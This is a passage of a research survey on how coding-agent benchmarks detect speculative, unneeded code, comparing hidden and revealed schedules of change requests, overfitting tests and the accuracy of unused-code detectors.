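If agents often built features that nobody needed, reviewers should notice. *What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) tracked 12,343 functions that agents wrote in 1,664 accepted pull requests. Only 323 of the functions (2.6%) were removed before acceptance. About three quarters of the pull requests were accepted without revision, and in the rest, 9.9% of the functions were removed.

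These rates don't reliably show how much of the code was unneeded. Developers may delete a useful function because the requirements changed or because another function already does the job, and a hurried reviewer may accept a function that nobody needs. Watanabe and colleagues also used GPT-4o to predict which functions would be deleted. The model's prediction was wrong for one deleted function, which it rated likely to survive because the code was readable and followed good practice. Well-written code can still be unnecessary, so speculative generality is hard to detect from the code's appearance.

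Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 545 rejected pull requests from agents and 109 from people, and recorded one main reason for each rejection. Eight of the agents' pull requests were rejected because they were too large to review, six because they added no value, and one because it was more complex than the problem warranted. None of the human pull requests was rejected for any of these reasons, but the human sample was much smaller.

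Reviewers rarely complained in writing about needless complexity, which is weak evidence that the problem was rare. They gave no explanation for 69% of the agents' rejected requests, and an over-engineered change might have had another fault that the reviewer mentioned first. The agents in both studies also date from 2025.

### A system that prepares for change

*MaintainCoder* tests the opposite approach by designing programs for later changes. It sends a problem through a series of language-model agents. One analyses the requirements, and another chooses a design pattern (a standard way of arranging classes) for each part of the program. Others design the classes, review the design, write the code and debug it.

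Its benchmark, MaintainBench, then has a second model modify the finished program. There are four kinds of change:

- an extension that uses the original function as part of something larger
- a change to the function's inputs or outputs that keeps the old ones working
- a switch to a different data structure
- the addition of error handling

The published design doesn't indicate that the system has information about these four kinds of change in advance. But all four changes build on the original program, and none removes a feature or makes part of the design pointless. Every program is also changed, so the benchmark never shows what happens when the extra structure is unnecessary.

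When GPT-4o-mini wrote the original programs for the APPS problems with MaintainCoder, a second model's later modifications succeeded within five attempts 50.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% without MaintainCoder. The share of the program that the second model had to change fell from 140% to 29% because the original programs were longer. The number of changed lines rose slightly, from 17.0 to 19.0. If these averages described one typical program, it would have had about 12 lines without MaintainCoder and 65 with it.

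The benchmark therefore doesn't penalize extra structure, which even improves the score on one of its measures. Adding 50 lines that the next change doesn't touch lowers the percentage of the program that has to change. The success rate doesn't have this flaw, but MaintainCoder's gains in success rate may come largely from debugging. In one experiment, the researchers left out the agent that runs the original code and repairs it.

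| Problems and model | Model alone | Full MaintainCoder | Without the debugging agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, GPT-4o-mini | 35.5% | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| APPS, DeepSeek-V3 | 59.5% | 62.5% | 48.5% |
| CodeContests, GPT-4o-mini | 24.2% | 32.6% | 28.0% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-V3 | 26.5% | 37.9% | 25.8% |
| xCodeEval, GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 27.3% | 17.2% |
| xCodeEval, DeepSeek-V3 | 21.9% | 36.7% | 28.1% |

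The full system beat the model alone in all six comparisons. Without debugging, the system did better in three and worse in three, so careful design on its own had no consistent benefit. A more elaborate program may have more places for mistakes, so the design might help only after another agent has fixed them.

The benefit also depends on which model makes the later change. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o-mini in this role on the APPS problems, MaintainCoder's advantage shrank from 15 points to 1 for programs written by GPT-4o-mini, but grew from 3 points to 8.5 for programs written by DeepSeek-V3. Although the added structure made success more likely in both cases, Gemini changed more lines in MaintainCoder's programs than in the plain ones, 37.0 against 26.8 for GPT-4o-mini and 34.7 against 26.8 for DeepSeek-V3.

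## Hiding or revealing the schedule of changes

Unneeded code rarely shows whether an agent wrote it to prepare for later requests. Benchmark designers can investigate this by controlling what the agent knows about those requests. SlopCodeBench and FeatureArc hide the schedule, so the agent sees each request only when it arrives. If the schedule is revealed, the agent learns about later requests before it starts and can prepare for them without guessing.

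### What the agent knows at the start

| Condition | What the agent knows when it starts code_search | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fully revealed | All five requests | Planning and carrying out known work |
| Partly revealed | That more languages are likely, or how likely | Weighing a possible need against the work of preparing for it |
| Hidden | The first request | Writing code that can take unannounced changes, and guessing what they will be |
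| Drawn at random | The first request, which has several possible sequels | Writing code that suits a range of futures |

With a fully revealed schedule, an agent does well if it finds a structure that suits all the requests and keeps to it. Every change it prepares for is certain to arrive, so the results don't show how it would behave if it had to guess what was coming. The results also depend on whether the agent implements the requests one at a time or all at once. In the second case, the test has only one checkpoint and nobody extends the finished code.

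A partly revealed schedule gives a direction, such as "we will probably add languages", or odds, such as a 70% chance. Stated odds let researchers check an agent's choices against the break-even rule, which in the worked example favours preparing only when the chance is above two thirds. The odds must be accurate, so about three in ten of the tasks that state a 70% chance must end without the change. If every such task adds the languages, agents that train on them will learn to read 70% as certainty. A vague direction is easier to write, but an agent may mistake it for a request and build the feature immediately.

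When the schedule is hidden, an agent can do well either by writing code that is easy to change or by guessing the later changes correctly. The schedule is no longer hidden if the agent can find later requests. In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SWE-STEPS from chains of 3 to 11 pull requests in Python projects. They cut off each project's recorded history at the starting point and blocked web browsing so that the agent couldn't look up the later changes. In FeatureArc, some documents revealed later versions of a feature, so Wang and colleagues restored those documents to their earlier state.

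Late or garbled requests are also a problem. In *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a controller determines when each requirement is disclosed. A record of what the agent saw shows whether the information arrived on time and unchanged, which the agent's success alone can't establish.

Drawing the next request at random makes a memorised schedule much less useful. Suppose code_search could continue in four equally likely ways: more languages, faster search of large folders, output for other programs, or no further request. A language interface would have a 25% chance of being useful, well below the two-thirds threshold. An agent would do better with a structure that helps in several of these cases. However, the same people would probably write all the continuations, so the requests could still reflect their habits. Each continuation also needs its own tests, and even three choices at each of the four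 later checkpoints would give 81 schedules.

Two agents are hard to compare if they are given different continuations of a task. Researchers could avoid this by copying each agent's folder after the first checkpoint and running every continuation from that copy. FeatureLoop, like most benchmarks of this type, has only one predefined continuation per task.

*EvoCode-Bench* proposes, for future work, an examiner agent that writes each request after looking at the tested agent's code and results, which would remove the fixed schedule. But every design makes only some changes easy, so an examiner that looks for weaknesses could always find a change that the current design handles badly. A low score might then reflect a skilful examiner more than a poor design, and different agents would face different tests.

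### The argument for hiding

The case for a hidden schedule has three premises and a conclusion:

- Users rarely list their later changes in advance, so a benchmark should test code against changes that nobody announced.
- An agent that knew the later requests could build for exactly those, and its score would say little about other changes.
- An agent that can't see a request can't prepare for it.
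- Therefore, an agent that does well on hidden requests has written code that is easy to change.

The claim about users is plausible. Wang and colleagues report on 8,728 episodes of work in code editors at Tencent, of which 43.5% included a follow-up message. According to a model's labels, 30.1% of the first follow-ups added a constraint, 19.7% clarified a requirement and 17.9% extended the functionality. The figures don't show how many of these follow-ups the users could have announced in advance, but many users evidently left something out of the first request. More than half of the episodes had no follow-up, although some of those users may have returned to the same code in a later episode.

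The claim about agents that know the schedule is also sound. The weak premise is that an agent can't prepare for a request it can't see. Even when the next request is hidden, the agent may still know how likely each kind is. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a newer benchmark, has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each, so an agent can expect at least four more requests after the first.

The kinds of change can be just as predictable. Every task in *EvoCode-Bench* includes at least one correction, which adjusts earlier behaviour, and at least one conflict, which overturns a core assumption. In one task, the agent spends 15 rounds building a command-line tool that processes data files. Rounds 5, 10 and 15 all change how the tool computes or records hashes, the short codes that show whether data have changed. An agent would handle all three more easily if it kept the choice of hash method in one place from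 the start. That is reasonable practice anyway, but a model trained on many such tasks might also learn to add configuration options that nobody needs.

Publishing the tasks makes the schedule even less secret, since models may train on them. Each EvoCode-Bench task folder contains the instructions, reference solutions and tests for every round, along with labels that mark each round as an extension, correction or conflict.

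The effort figures in the worked example (3 units to build early and carry, 1 to remove, 5 to add later) show roughly how much an agent can gain from knowing only the odds of a change. The table compares an agent that never prepares, one that knows only how often the change arrives, and one that knows each task's schedule.

| Chance that the change arrives | Never prepares | Knows the odds | Knows the schedule | Share of the possible saving gained from the odds |
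|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 14% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 78% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100% |

If the change arrives half the time, knowing the odds doesn't help the agent, so hiding the schedule works as intended. If it arrives 90% of the time, an agent that always prepares for it gets 78% of the saving it would get from seeing the schedule. The agent doesn't have to calculate the odds, because a habit learned in training would have the same effect. The argument for hiding the schedule therefore holds only if the benchmark's changes vary enough or their regularities match those of real use.

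### The argument for revealing

The argument for revealing the schedule is that preparing for a known change is planning rather than speculation. If every agent receives the schedule, none gains from having learned which changes the benchmark usually makes, so differences in score should reflect how well the agents plan and carry out the work.

An agent that sees the schedule knows which features will be needed, but it still has to decide when to build them. In his insurance example, Fowler advised the team to wait even though it already expected to need piracy pricing. A score that ignores the cost of carry would not measure how well the agent times its work.

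Even if every agent receives the schedule of requests, a model that saw the reference solutions in training still has an advantage.

Revealing the schedule makes one kind of unneeded code easier to identify. If the schedule for code_search includes more languages but no web interface, an agent that adds a web interface has built something nobody will request. If the schedule were hidden, researchers would have to argue about whether the web interface was a reasonable guess.

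The drawback of revealing the schedule is that the test no longer measures judgement under uncertainty. Suppose one agent prepares only for likely changes and another prepares for every change it can think of. Both may follow a revealed schedule perfectly. A company that tests them only this way won't find out which one adds a plug-in system for a user who has said nothing about the future. Such users need an agent that can judge when to wait.

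### FeatureLoop's three workflows

Feng and colleagues ran all 61 FeatureLoop tasks in three ways. For each task, the starting code, final requirements, and tests for success were the same in all three. With 12 models, this gave 732 runs of each kind.

| Workflow | Average responses per task | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements at the start | 1 | 40.3% |
| Progressive requests | At most 3.4 | 51.6% |
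| Progressive requests, with reports of failures | About 5.6 | 64.1% |

A response here is everything the agent does after one message, including editing files and running commands. Every model did 5.0 to 19.7 percentage points better when users made requests progressively than when they gave all the requirements at the start. Every model improved further when users reported failures.

These results do not show that knowing more about the future makes agents do worse, because the conditions also differed in other ways. An agent given all the requirements at once had one session to meet them. An agent given progressive requests returned to the code for each one, so it could concentrate on one part and had another chance to notice earlier mistakes. FeatureLoop also skips requests for behaviour that already works, so an agent that receives a request can infer that something is missing. Failure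 reports add further information and responses, and they raised average tokens per run by 47.2%.

Extra working time can raise success even when the agent learns nothing new about the requirements. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) gave agents the requirements for every unit of work at the start of each of its 112 tasks. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, finished 17.0% of the tasks in a single working session and 25.0% when an outer loop made it continue after the session ended. This 8-point gain is not far below the 11.3-point gap between FeatureLoop's first two workflows. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but extra responses could plausibly explain much of FeatureLoop's gap.

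A fairer comparison would reveal all the requirements at the start and then send the same number of later messages, each telling the agent to work on the next part. FeatureLoop's first workflow has no such messages, so its results can't separate the effect of knowing the requirements early from the effect of responding more times.

### Two other comparisons

Shastry and colleagues came closer to equalizing effort between the two settings of SWE-STEPS. In one setting, the agent received pull requests one at a time, with up to three rounds of work on each. In the other, it received the whole chain at once and could divide the same total number of rounds however it liked. In both settings, the agent saw the error messages if the tests failed after a round.

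Across five models and 15 tasks, agents completed 160 of 400 pull requests when they received them one at a time and 149 when they received the whole chain at once. Three models did better with single requests and two with the whole chain. The difference is too small to favour either setting. The comparison is also still confounded, because agents with the whole chain had a separate planning step and their runs cost 1.4 to 2.2 times as much per task, despite the equal limits.

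Knowing the changes in advance may also have helped little in these tasks. Only 48.7% of the tasks in the full benchmark contain pull requests that depend on one another. The agent also receives the names and signatures of the functions it has to write, which settles part of the design.

Receiving requests one at a time sometimes led the agent to work on an earlier request instead of the current one. A model classified the 45 failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this setting and attributed 20 of them to this mistake. In one case, the agent was supposed to fix a bug in the data library pandas, but it saw test results left over from a previous pull request and implemented that pull request again.

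Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When the Specification Emerges*, found that coding agents did clearly better with complete information. They turned 20 machine-learning papers into coding tasks and tested Claude Code and Codex on them. In the gradual condition, the agent received about 60 requests that began with a deliberately vague idea and disclosed the method bit by bit. In the other condition, it received the complete paper at the start.

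The final score runs from 0 to 1. Half of it measures how faithfully the program implements the method's components, and the other half measures how much the final program reuses the code in its separate modules. Claude Code scored 0.530 with the complete paper and 0.414 with gradual requests. Codex scored 0.550 and 0.479, respectively.

Reuse accounts for about two thirds of the gap for Claude Code and nearly all of it for Codex. When requests came gradually, the final code reused about 15% of what the modules offered, compared with about 30% when the agent had the paper. In one task, the agent built a module for a three-part calculation in response to a request, but it didn't use the module in the final program, where it dropped one part of the calculation and changed another.

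The complete paper gave the agent information earlier than the gradual requests did, and probably more clearly. Yan and colleagues checked whether an agent could recover each component of the method from the gradual requests. On average, 99% of a paper's components were at least weakly recoverable, but the requests stated only 67% of them explicitly.

A further experiment suggests that Claude Code implemented the components less faithfully mostly because it lost track of earlier requests, not because it couldn't foresee later ones. Yan and colleagues built ProjectGuard, which records the design decisions made so far and gives the agent a brief before each request. ProjectGuard doesn't reveal later requests, but with it Claude Code recovered 90% of the loss in faithfulness.

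Agents may also settle on an interpretation too early. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes simulations of more than 200,000 conversations in which 15 models received instructions either all at once or over several turns. When the instructions came gradually, the models made early assumptions and often failed to recover after later turns supplied the missing details. The models weren't editing files or running code, so the effect may be larger or smaller for coding agents.

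| Comparison | Everything at the start | Gradual requests | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureLoop | 40.3% of runs succeed | 51.6% of runs succeed | More responses with gradual requests |
| SWE-STEPS | 149 of 400 pull requests | 160 of 400 pull requests | A planning step and higher spending with everything at the start |
| Yan and colleagues, Claude Code | 0.530 | 0.414 | Clearer information with everything at the start |
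| Yan and colleagues, Codex | 0.550 | 0.479 | Clearer information with everything at the start |

The results point in different directions, and in each case something other than the timing of the information could be responsible.

### Which benchmarks penalise early commitment

An agent commits early when it builds its code around a guess the user hasn't confirmed. This may lower its score, mainly when later requests can contradict the guess.

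| Benchmark | When the agent sees later requests | Can they overturn earlier work? | Penalty for a wrong early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCode-Bench | One at a time | Yes, in every task | Clearest |
| Yan and colleagues' benchmark | One at a time | Yes, as the method becomes clearer | Moderate |
| SWE-STEPS, single requests | One at a time | Not by design | Only if the early code gets in the way |
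| LoopsBench | All at the start | No | Small |
| CCBench | All in one instruction | No later requests | None from later requests |

In *EvoCode-Bench*, a conflict can require the agent to replace a file format or a method it has already built, and the tests then accept only the new behaviour. In early rounds, agents passed 43.2% of extensions, 31.9% of corrections and 25.0% of conflicts, but the differences shrank in later rounds. The pass rates don't show how much of the difficulty came from early design choices, since a request that overturns an assumption may be harder in itself.

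EvoCode-Bench penalises agents for committing to one particular answer, but it may reward flexibility that other projects don't need, such as a configurable hash method. The benchmark guarantees a conflict in every task, which probably gives agents too much reason to expect one.

Li and colleagues leave out of LoopsBench any task in which a later requirement deliberately replaces an earlier one. Agents can read the requirements and tests for all the units from the beginning. The evaluator activates the tests in order of dependency, but only for scoring. An agent can still plan badly or break its earlier work, but it has no reason to guess what the user will want.

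The company CodeCrafters published CCBench in 2026. According to Wang and colleagues, the benchmark gives the agent all the stages in a single instruction, so the agent never has to revise its finished code to meet a new request. CCBench can test whether an agent copes with a long specification, but not whether it has prepared for unannounced changes.

### Running each task both ways

Researchers could isolate the effect of knowing the schedule by running each task twice, once with the schedule hidden and once with it revealed. For code_search, both versions would have the same five requests, tests and time limits, and the agent would implement one request at a time. In the revealed version, every prompt would also include the full list of requests, because SlopCodeBench erases the conversation between checkpoints, and would tell the agent to implement only the current one. The hidden version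 would include a neutral passage of the same length to control for the longer prompt.

The tests at the first checkpoint cover only the first request, so the list of later requests can't directly help an agent pass those tests. If an agent scores lower there in the revealed version, the list probably distracted it or led it to build too much at once. At later checkpoints, a higher score in the revealed version would show that advance notice helped.

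Equal scores with the schedule hidden and revealed could mean that the changes need no preparation, that the agent can't use the schedule, or that it prepared for the right changes without seeing them. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare the code from the first checkpoint under both conditions.

| Later scores | Code at the first checkpoint | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
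| Revealed version higher | More preparation in the revealed version | The agent used the notice and had not already prepared |
| Equal | The same preparation in both versions | The agent prepares for these changes without notice |
| Equal | No preparation in either version | The agent ignores the list, or sees no need to prepare |
| Equal | More preparation in the revealed version | The preparation made no difference to the score |
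| Hidden version higher | More preparation in the revealed version | The agent built ahead and made mistakes, or the list distracted it |

A third version would make the code easier to interpret. It would end after the first checkpoint, and its prompt would state that no further requests will follow. Suppose an agent builds a language interface in 85% of revealed runs, 80% of hidden runs and 10% of runs with no further requests. The agent can clearly leave the interface out, but when the schedule is hidden it behaves almost as it does when the schedule is revealed. If it instead built the interface in 80% of runs in all three versions, it would be following a fixed habit and ignoring the information in the prompt about future requests.

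Even the 85, 80 and 10% pattern wouldn't show where the agent's expectation came from. The agent might have inferred it from the two language fields in the specification or learned it from the benchmark's other tasks. Researchers would need tasks with different kinds of change to tell which.

Researchers could also have agents start coding only after the last request, as *SpecPath* (2026) does with different series of requests that lead to the same final requirements. If an agent did much better this way than with an ordinary hidden schedule, its worse results under that schedule would more likely come from its earlier code than from the gradual arrival of the requests.

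Each version would need several runs per task, because agents are inconsistent. In EvoCode-Bench, each agent attempted every task four times. Among rounds that an agent passed at least once, it passed 67% of first rounds in all four attempts, but 20% of fifth rounds. *SpecPath* also found that average success can stay the same while the successful runs change, so researchers should compare the versions task by task as well as on average.

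## Testing whether an agent has overfitted to the changes

Running a task twice, first with the schedule of changes hidden and then with it revealed, can show that an agent prepares for changes it hasn't been told about, but not whether it prepares well in general or only for the changes that benchmarks usually make. Researchers have to vary the changes to tell which is true.

A good designer writes code that helps with many kinds of change, so it should keep its lead over other agents when the change is of an unfamiliar kind, whereas an overfitted agent should lose much of its lead. An overfitted agent should also keep building for the familiar change even when nothing in the task suggests a further request and none comes.

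Either sign alone could have a cause other than overfitting. An agent may do worse on unfamiliar changes because it has practised making the familiar ones, even if it never prepares for them. An agent that adds interfaces to everything may have picked up the habit from textbooks. Four tests could help separate these explanations, and researchers have used parts of three.

| Test | Sign of overfitting | Use so far |
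|---|---|---|
| Kinds of change kept out of training | A larger drop on those kinds than other agents show | A proposal for sequential tasks |
| Several continuations of one first request | Code that suits one continuation and hinders the others | MaintainBench, for a single later change |
| Sequences that stop early or withdraw a requirement | Structure that no longer has a purpose | EvoCode-Bench overturns requirements, but unannounced stops are a proposal |
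| A blind guess of the next request | Good guesses that the request itself doesn't support | FeatureLoop's audit used blind guesses, but comparing them with and without other tasks is a proposal |

### Changes the agent has not practised

The most direct test keeps some kinds of change away from the agent until the end:

1. Sort the changes in a large set of tasks into kinds, such as adding a file format, adding user accounts or removing a feature.
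2. Set some kinds aside, and leave them out of both the training tasks and the published ones.
3. Train the agent on the remaining kinds.
4. Write new tasks with similar first requests. Continue half of them with a practised kind of change and half with a kind that the agent has not met.
5. Compare the drop in the agent's pass rate with the drop for other agents.

The result depends on how the researchers define a kind of change. If they train an agent on new file formats and test it on new programming languages, the same habit of adding interfaces may help with both, in which case they will find no drop. Each kind should therefore group changes that the same preparation would make easier. Existing categories are usually broader. For example, Pan and colleagues drew their tasks from bug fixes, feature additions, interface modifications, robustness improvements and compatibility changes. Adding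 a language and adding user accounts would both count as feature additions, although they need different preparation.

Outside researchers can't control what a commercial model was trained on, so they can only choose changes that are rare in public benchmarks, such as removing a feature, and assume the model was trained less on them.

### Several continuations of one first request

Researchers can also copy an agent's finished first version and give each copy a different second request. Code overfitted to adding languages, for example, would make a request for another language easier and the other requests harder. Because all the copies start from identical code, differences between them can't come from luck in the first version.

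MaintainBench already works this way on a small scale, since it applies four kinds of change to each starting problem. *MaintainCoder* defines the maintenance cost of a program as the expected total cost of all its future changes, with later changes counting for less. That total is impractical to measure, so the benchmark looks one change ahead and averages over N alternatives:

estimated cost = (cost of change 1 + … + cost of change N) / N

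A test for overfitting has to report each kind of change separately. An average across changes suits a general measure of maintainability, but it can hide overfitting. Suppose one program needs 10 changed lines to add a language and 50 for each of three other changes, while another needs 40 for each of the four. Both average 40 lines, but only in the first does adding a language take far fewer lines than the other changes.

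If the original agent also makes the second change, its result depends on both the quality of its first version and its skill at the new task. MaintainBench instead has the same second agent extend every agent's code, so differences in the results come mainly from the code.

### Sequences that stop or withdraw a requirement

A benchmark could end some tasks after the first request without warning the agent. These tasks would start with the same kind of request as the longer ones, so the agent couldn't adjust its design for them. Researchers would then look for code that serves no current requirement and check whether it matches the benchmark's usual next change. An agent that builds a language interface in a task that never mentions languages shows the second sign of overfitting.

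Withdrawing a requirement tests whether the agent can undo its preparation. After code_search has gained support for JavaScript and C++, the user might write that the team now uses only Python. The tests would check that the tool ignores JavaScript and C++ files again. A reviewer would check whether the agent had removed the structure needed only for multiple languages or had only disabled the extra languages. The conflicts in EvoCode-Bench are similar, but they usually replace one behaviour with another, so the agent may still need the general structure afterwards.

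The score needs a separate measure of leftover code, because a pass rate would miss most of the overfitting these tests are meant to detect. Benchmark designers also need to choose carefully what share of tasks stop, because agents that train on the benchmark will learn to expect that share.

### Guessing the next request

Researchers can also have a model predict the next request. They would show it the first request and prompt it for three predictions of the second, in a separate session so that the prompt doesn't affect how it codes. Another copy of the model would do the same after reading several complete tasks from the benchmark. A judge who didn't know which copy made which prediction would compare the predictions with the actual request.

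If the model guesses better after reading the other tasks, the benchmark's changes follow a pattern that an agent could learn. But the examples may simply have taught the model how software tends to grow, so a third copy should read the same number of change histories from real projects. Only a larger improvement than the third copy's would suggest patterns specific to the benchmark.

The closest precedent is the audit by Feng and colleagues, in which annotators predicted later requests before reading them. The annotators predicted from the task alone, so the audit measures how predictable the later requests are from each task, but not how much seeing the benchmark's other tasks would improve the predictions.

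In an extreme case, *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same eight steps in all 542 of its tasks. After the original request, the user asks for input validation, then broader input types, caching, a new function, a class structure, logging or usage statistics, and a faster algorithm. The wording is also fixed, apart from details such as the function's name. A model that had read one complete task could predict every request after the first in the other 541. Without that exposure, it would have little reason to expect caching at the fourth step.

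Ma and colleagues chose the fixed order to compare how often models break earlier behaviour, and they don't present it as the only realistic one. Their tests check whether the original behaviour survives, so an agent gets no direct credit for adding a cache early. But if a benchmark tested the new features, an agent could exploit this order very easily.

A correct guess shows only that a model can predict the change, since the model may still wait for the request before building anything. If a model reads the first code_search specification and names JavaScript and C++ exactly, it may remember that problem from training, so the test should use tasks written after the model's training ended.

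### Measuring flexibility that nobody uses

To recognise overbuilding when a sequence stops, researchers need to count flexibility that serves no current purpose. All four available measures also flag legitimate code.

| Measure | Example in the first version of code_search | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces with one implementation | A general language interface that only the Python search uses | Interfaces that a framework requires, or that plug-ins outside the project implement |
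| Parameters that only ever take one value | A function whose language argument is always "python" | Settings that users may change, and arguments that a library's conventions require |
| Code that no current requirement exercises | A reader for Java files that never runs | Error handling, recovery and data migration |
| Code whose deletion leaves all current tests passing | A search for plug-ins that never finds any | Useful behaviour that the tests don't check |

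A program can count the implementations of each interface from the source code. Finding parameters that only ever take one value requires recording the values each function receives while the tests run. To find code that no requirement exercises, researchers can run examples of everything the specification asks for and note which lines never execute. Deleting code and rerunning the tests also catches lines that run but don't affect the test results.

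These measures find different things. An interface with one implementation may run every time the tool searches a file, so a record of executed lines would not flag it. The single-value measure would flag the "languages" field in code_search, which accepts only "python" at first, even though the specification requires that field, so someone has to compare the flagged code with the specification.

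Weak tests cause many of the false alarms in the deletion measure. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) searched 21 open-source Java projects for methods that the tests run but whose contents can be deleted without making any test fail. It found 2,540 among 28,808 methods (9%), with the share in individual projects ranging from 1% to 46%. One such method raises an error when an operation receives fewer than two inputs. Six tests ran it, but always with more than two inputs, so they still passed when the check was removed. In the project with the highest share, most of the flagged methods added details to medical images that the tests never checked.

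Deletion produced a similar problem in the study by Goel and colleagues. The task tests alone marked 33% of all the developers' code blocks as unneeded. The researchers' small extra programs brought that share down to 3%. (The 13.6% reported earlier for developers is an average over their patches, which gives a large patch no more weight than a small one.)

In another check, Goel and colleagues found that 43% of the agents' flagged blocks lay outside every function the developer had changed, compared with 18% of all the agents' blocks. The measure therefore helps identify code that a developer would not have written, but it is often wrong about individual blocks.

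Deletion can also miss unneeded code when several pieces depend on one another. Suppose an agent adds a file that manages plug-ins and a line in the main program that loads it. Deleting only the file makes the program crash, so a test that removes one block at a time would count the file as needed, even if deleting both pieces would change nothing. *TRIM* reduces this problem by trying to remove large groups of edits first, then whole files, and finally single edits. It shortened agents' patches by about 18% to 33% with little loss of correctness. In one Linux repair, only three of the 21 lines an agent had changed were necessary.

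### How accurate the detection tools are

Programmers treat speculative generality as a "code smell", a feature that suggests a design problem. Many tools look for such smells or for unnecessary code, but there appear to be no published figures for how accurately they detect speculative generality alone. The results for related problems are discouraging.

Haas, Niedermayr and colleagues (2019), in *Is Static Analysis Able to Identify Unnecessary Source Code?*, tried to find files a project could delete by looking for those that rarely change and that few other files depend on. Developers of five projects reviewed 50 of the method's recommendations, and 17 (34%) pointed to unnecessary code.

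The researchers also ran UCDetector, a tool that finds unreferenced classes, on 241 classes from those recommendations. It flagged 76, but developers considered only 24 of them unnecessary, so about two thirds of its warnings were wrong. It also missed 38 of the 62 classes that developers considered unnecessary. Most of the wrongly flagged classes were in use, but the program loaded them at runtime through connections that the tool could not detect in the code.

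Some of the false alarms that Haas and colleagues list would be especially troublesome in a search for speculative generality, including extension points for plug-ins, interfaces and abstract classes that seldom change, and parts of unfinished features. The developers of Jenkins, which has thousands of plug-ins, rejected all ten recommendations they received. Extensibility is one of Jenkins's main design goals, and its developers can't see all the outside code that depends on it. An agent's program in SlopCodeBench starts from an empty folder and has no outside plug-ins, so false alarms about extension points should be rarer there.

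Language models can read a request as well as the code, which might help them judge whether an abstraction has a purpose. *Benchmarking LLM for Code Smells Detection* (Sadik and Govind, 2025) tested two models on finding code smells in a small restaurant program written in four languages. The "dispensables" group of smells includes speculative generality along with dead code, duplication and needless comments.

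| Model | Share of its "dispensables" warnings that were correct | Share of actual cases it found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.0 | 82% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 37% |

Even these modest figures are doubtful, because GPT-4.0 has 18 correct detections for the whole group but 31 for dead code, which is only one part of that group. The paper's summary of individual smells doesn't list speculative generality, and a single small program is a narrow test.

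*Beyond Strict Rules* (Souza, Santana et al., 2026) made a stronger comparison, in which 76 developers judged 268 pieces of code from 30 Java projects. Language models did well at finding oversized classes and methods, but had mixed results on smells that depend more on context. The study covered nine smells that existing tools support well, and speculative generality wasn't one of them. It would probably be among the harder smells to detect, because the same interface can be necessary under one set of requirements and pointless under another.

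At this level of accuracy, a raw count of unused structures is weak evidence about a single agent. Comparing two agents on the same tasks with the same measure is more useful, because false alarms that affect both about equally will largely cancel out. Reviewers who don't know which agent wrote the code can then check a sample of the remaining cases.

### A worked comparison

The following example uses invented numbers. Two agents attempt tasks that continue with familiar kinds of change and tasks that continue with unfamiliar ones.

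| Agent | Familiar changes passed | Unfamiliar changes passed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| B | 45% | 42% | 3 points |

The drops differ by 27 points. On a benchmark with only familiar changes, agent A would lead agent B by 15 points. But A trails by 12 points on unfamiliar changes, so B would be the better choice for anyone who expects more than about 56% of their changes to be unfamiliar.

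A real test would have to show that a 27-point difference was not chance. If each agent attempts n tasks with each type of change, and all the results are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.58) / n]

which is about 1.90 / √n. The table also gives the chance that a test of each size would detect the difference if it were real.

| Tasks per agent and type of change | Margin of error | Chance of detecting the difference |
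|---|---|---|
| 18 | 45 points | 22% |
| 40 | 30 points | 42% |
| 100 | 19 points | 79% |
| 160 | 15 points | 94% |

With 40 tasks in each cell, the margin of error is larger than the difference, so a benchmark of a few dozen tasks could easily miss even an effect this large. SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, which would leave 18 each for familiar and unfamiliar changes if split equally. Counting checkpoints instead of problems wouldn't solve this, because checkpoints aren't independent. To detect a 10-point difference about 80% of the time, researchers would need roughly 740 tasks per cell.

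Giving both agents the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. Some tasks are hard for every agent, and comparing results task by task removes part of that variation. If the agents' results on the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the margin with 40 tasks would shrink from 30 points to about 21, which is less than the 27-point difference. Repeating each task also helps, but it only reduces the variation due to luck in individual runs. Ten attempts at each of 18 tasks still provide little evidence of how the agents would do on other tasks.

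### Whether unfamiliar changes are just harder

Agent A loses half of its passes on unfamiliar changes, while agent B loses about one in fifteen. This counts against the explanation that A does worse because the unfamiliar changes are harder. Adding user accounts to a search tool might take more work than adding a language, whatever an agent trained on, but that difficulty should have lowered B's pass rate substantially too.

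However, B isn't a perfect control, because it may have practised the changes that the researchers call unfamiliar, or have strengths that suit them. A better control would be a second copy of agent A's original model, trained on the same number of tasks but with the familiar and unfamiliar kinds of change swapped. If each copy did better on the changes it had practised, difficulty alone could not explain the results, because it would make both copies do better on the same kind of change.

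A human baseline provides another check. Researchers would ask programmers who have never seen the benchmark to extend the same starting programs, then record their pass rates and how long they took. If the programmers found both types of change about equally hard, A's large drop would need an explanation other than difficulty. But most programmers have added a file format at some point, and fewer have removed a feature cleanly, so their results, too, would reflect both difficulty and practice.

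Researchers can match the changes for difficulty before the test begins. Ma and colleagues grouped their starting tasks by the length of the reference solution and also used the share of first attempts that passed. Length is a crude guide to difficulty, as they acknowledge, because a short change may require a long search for the right place to make it.

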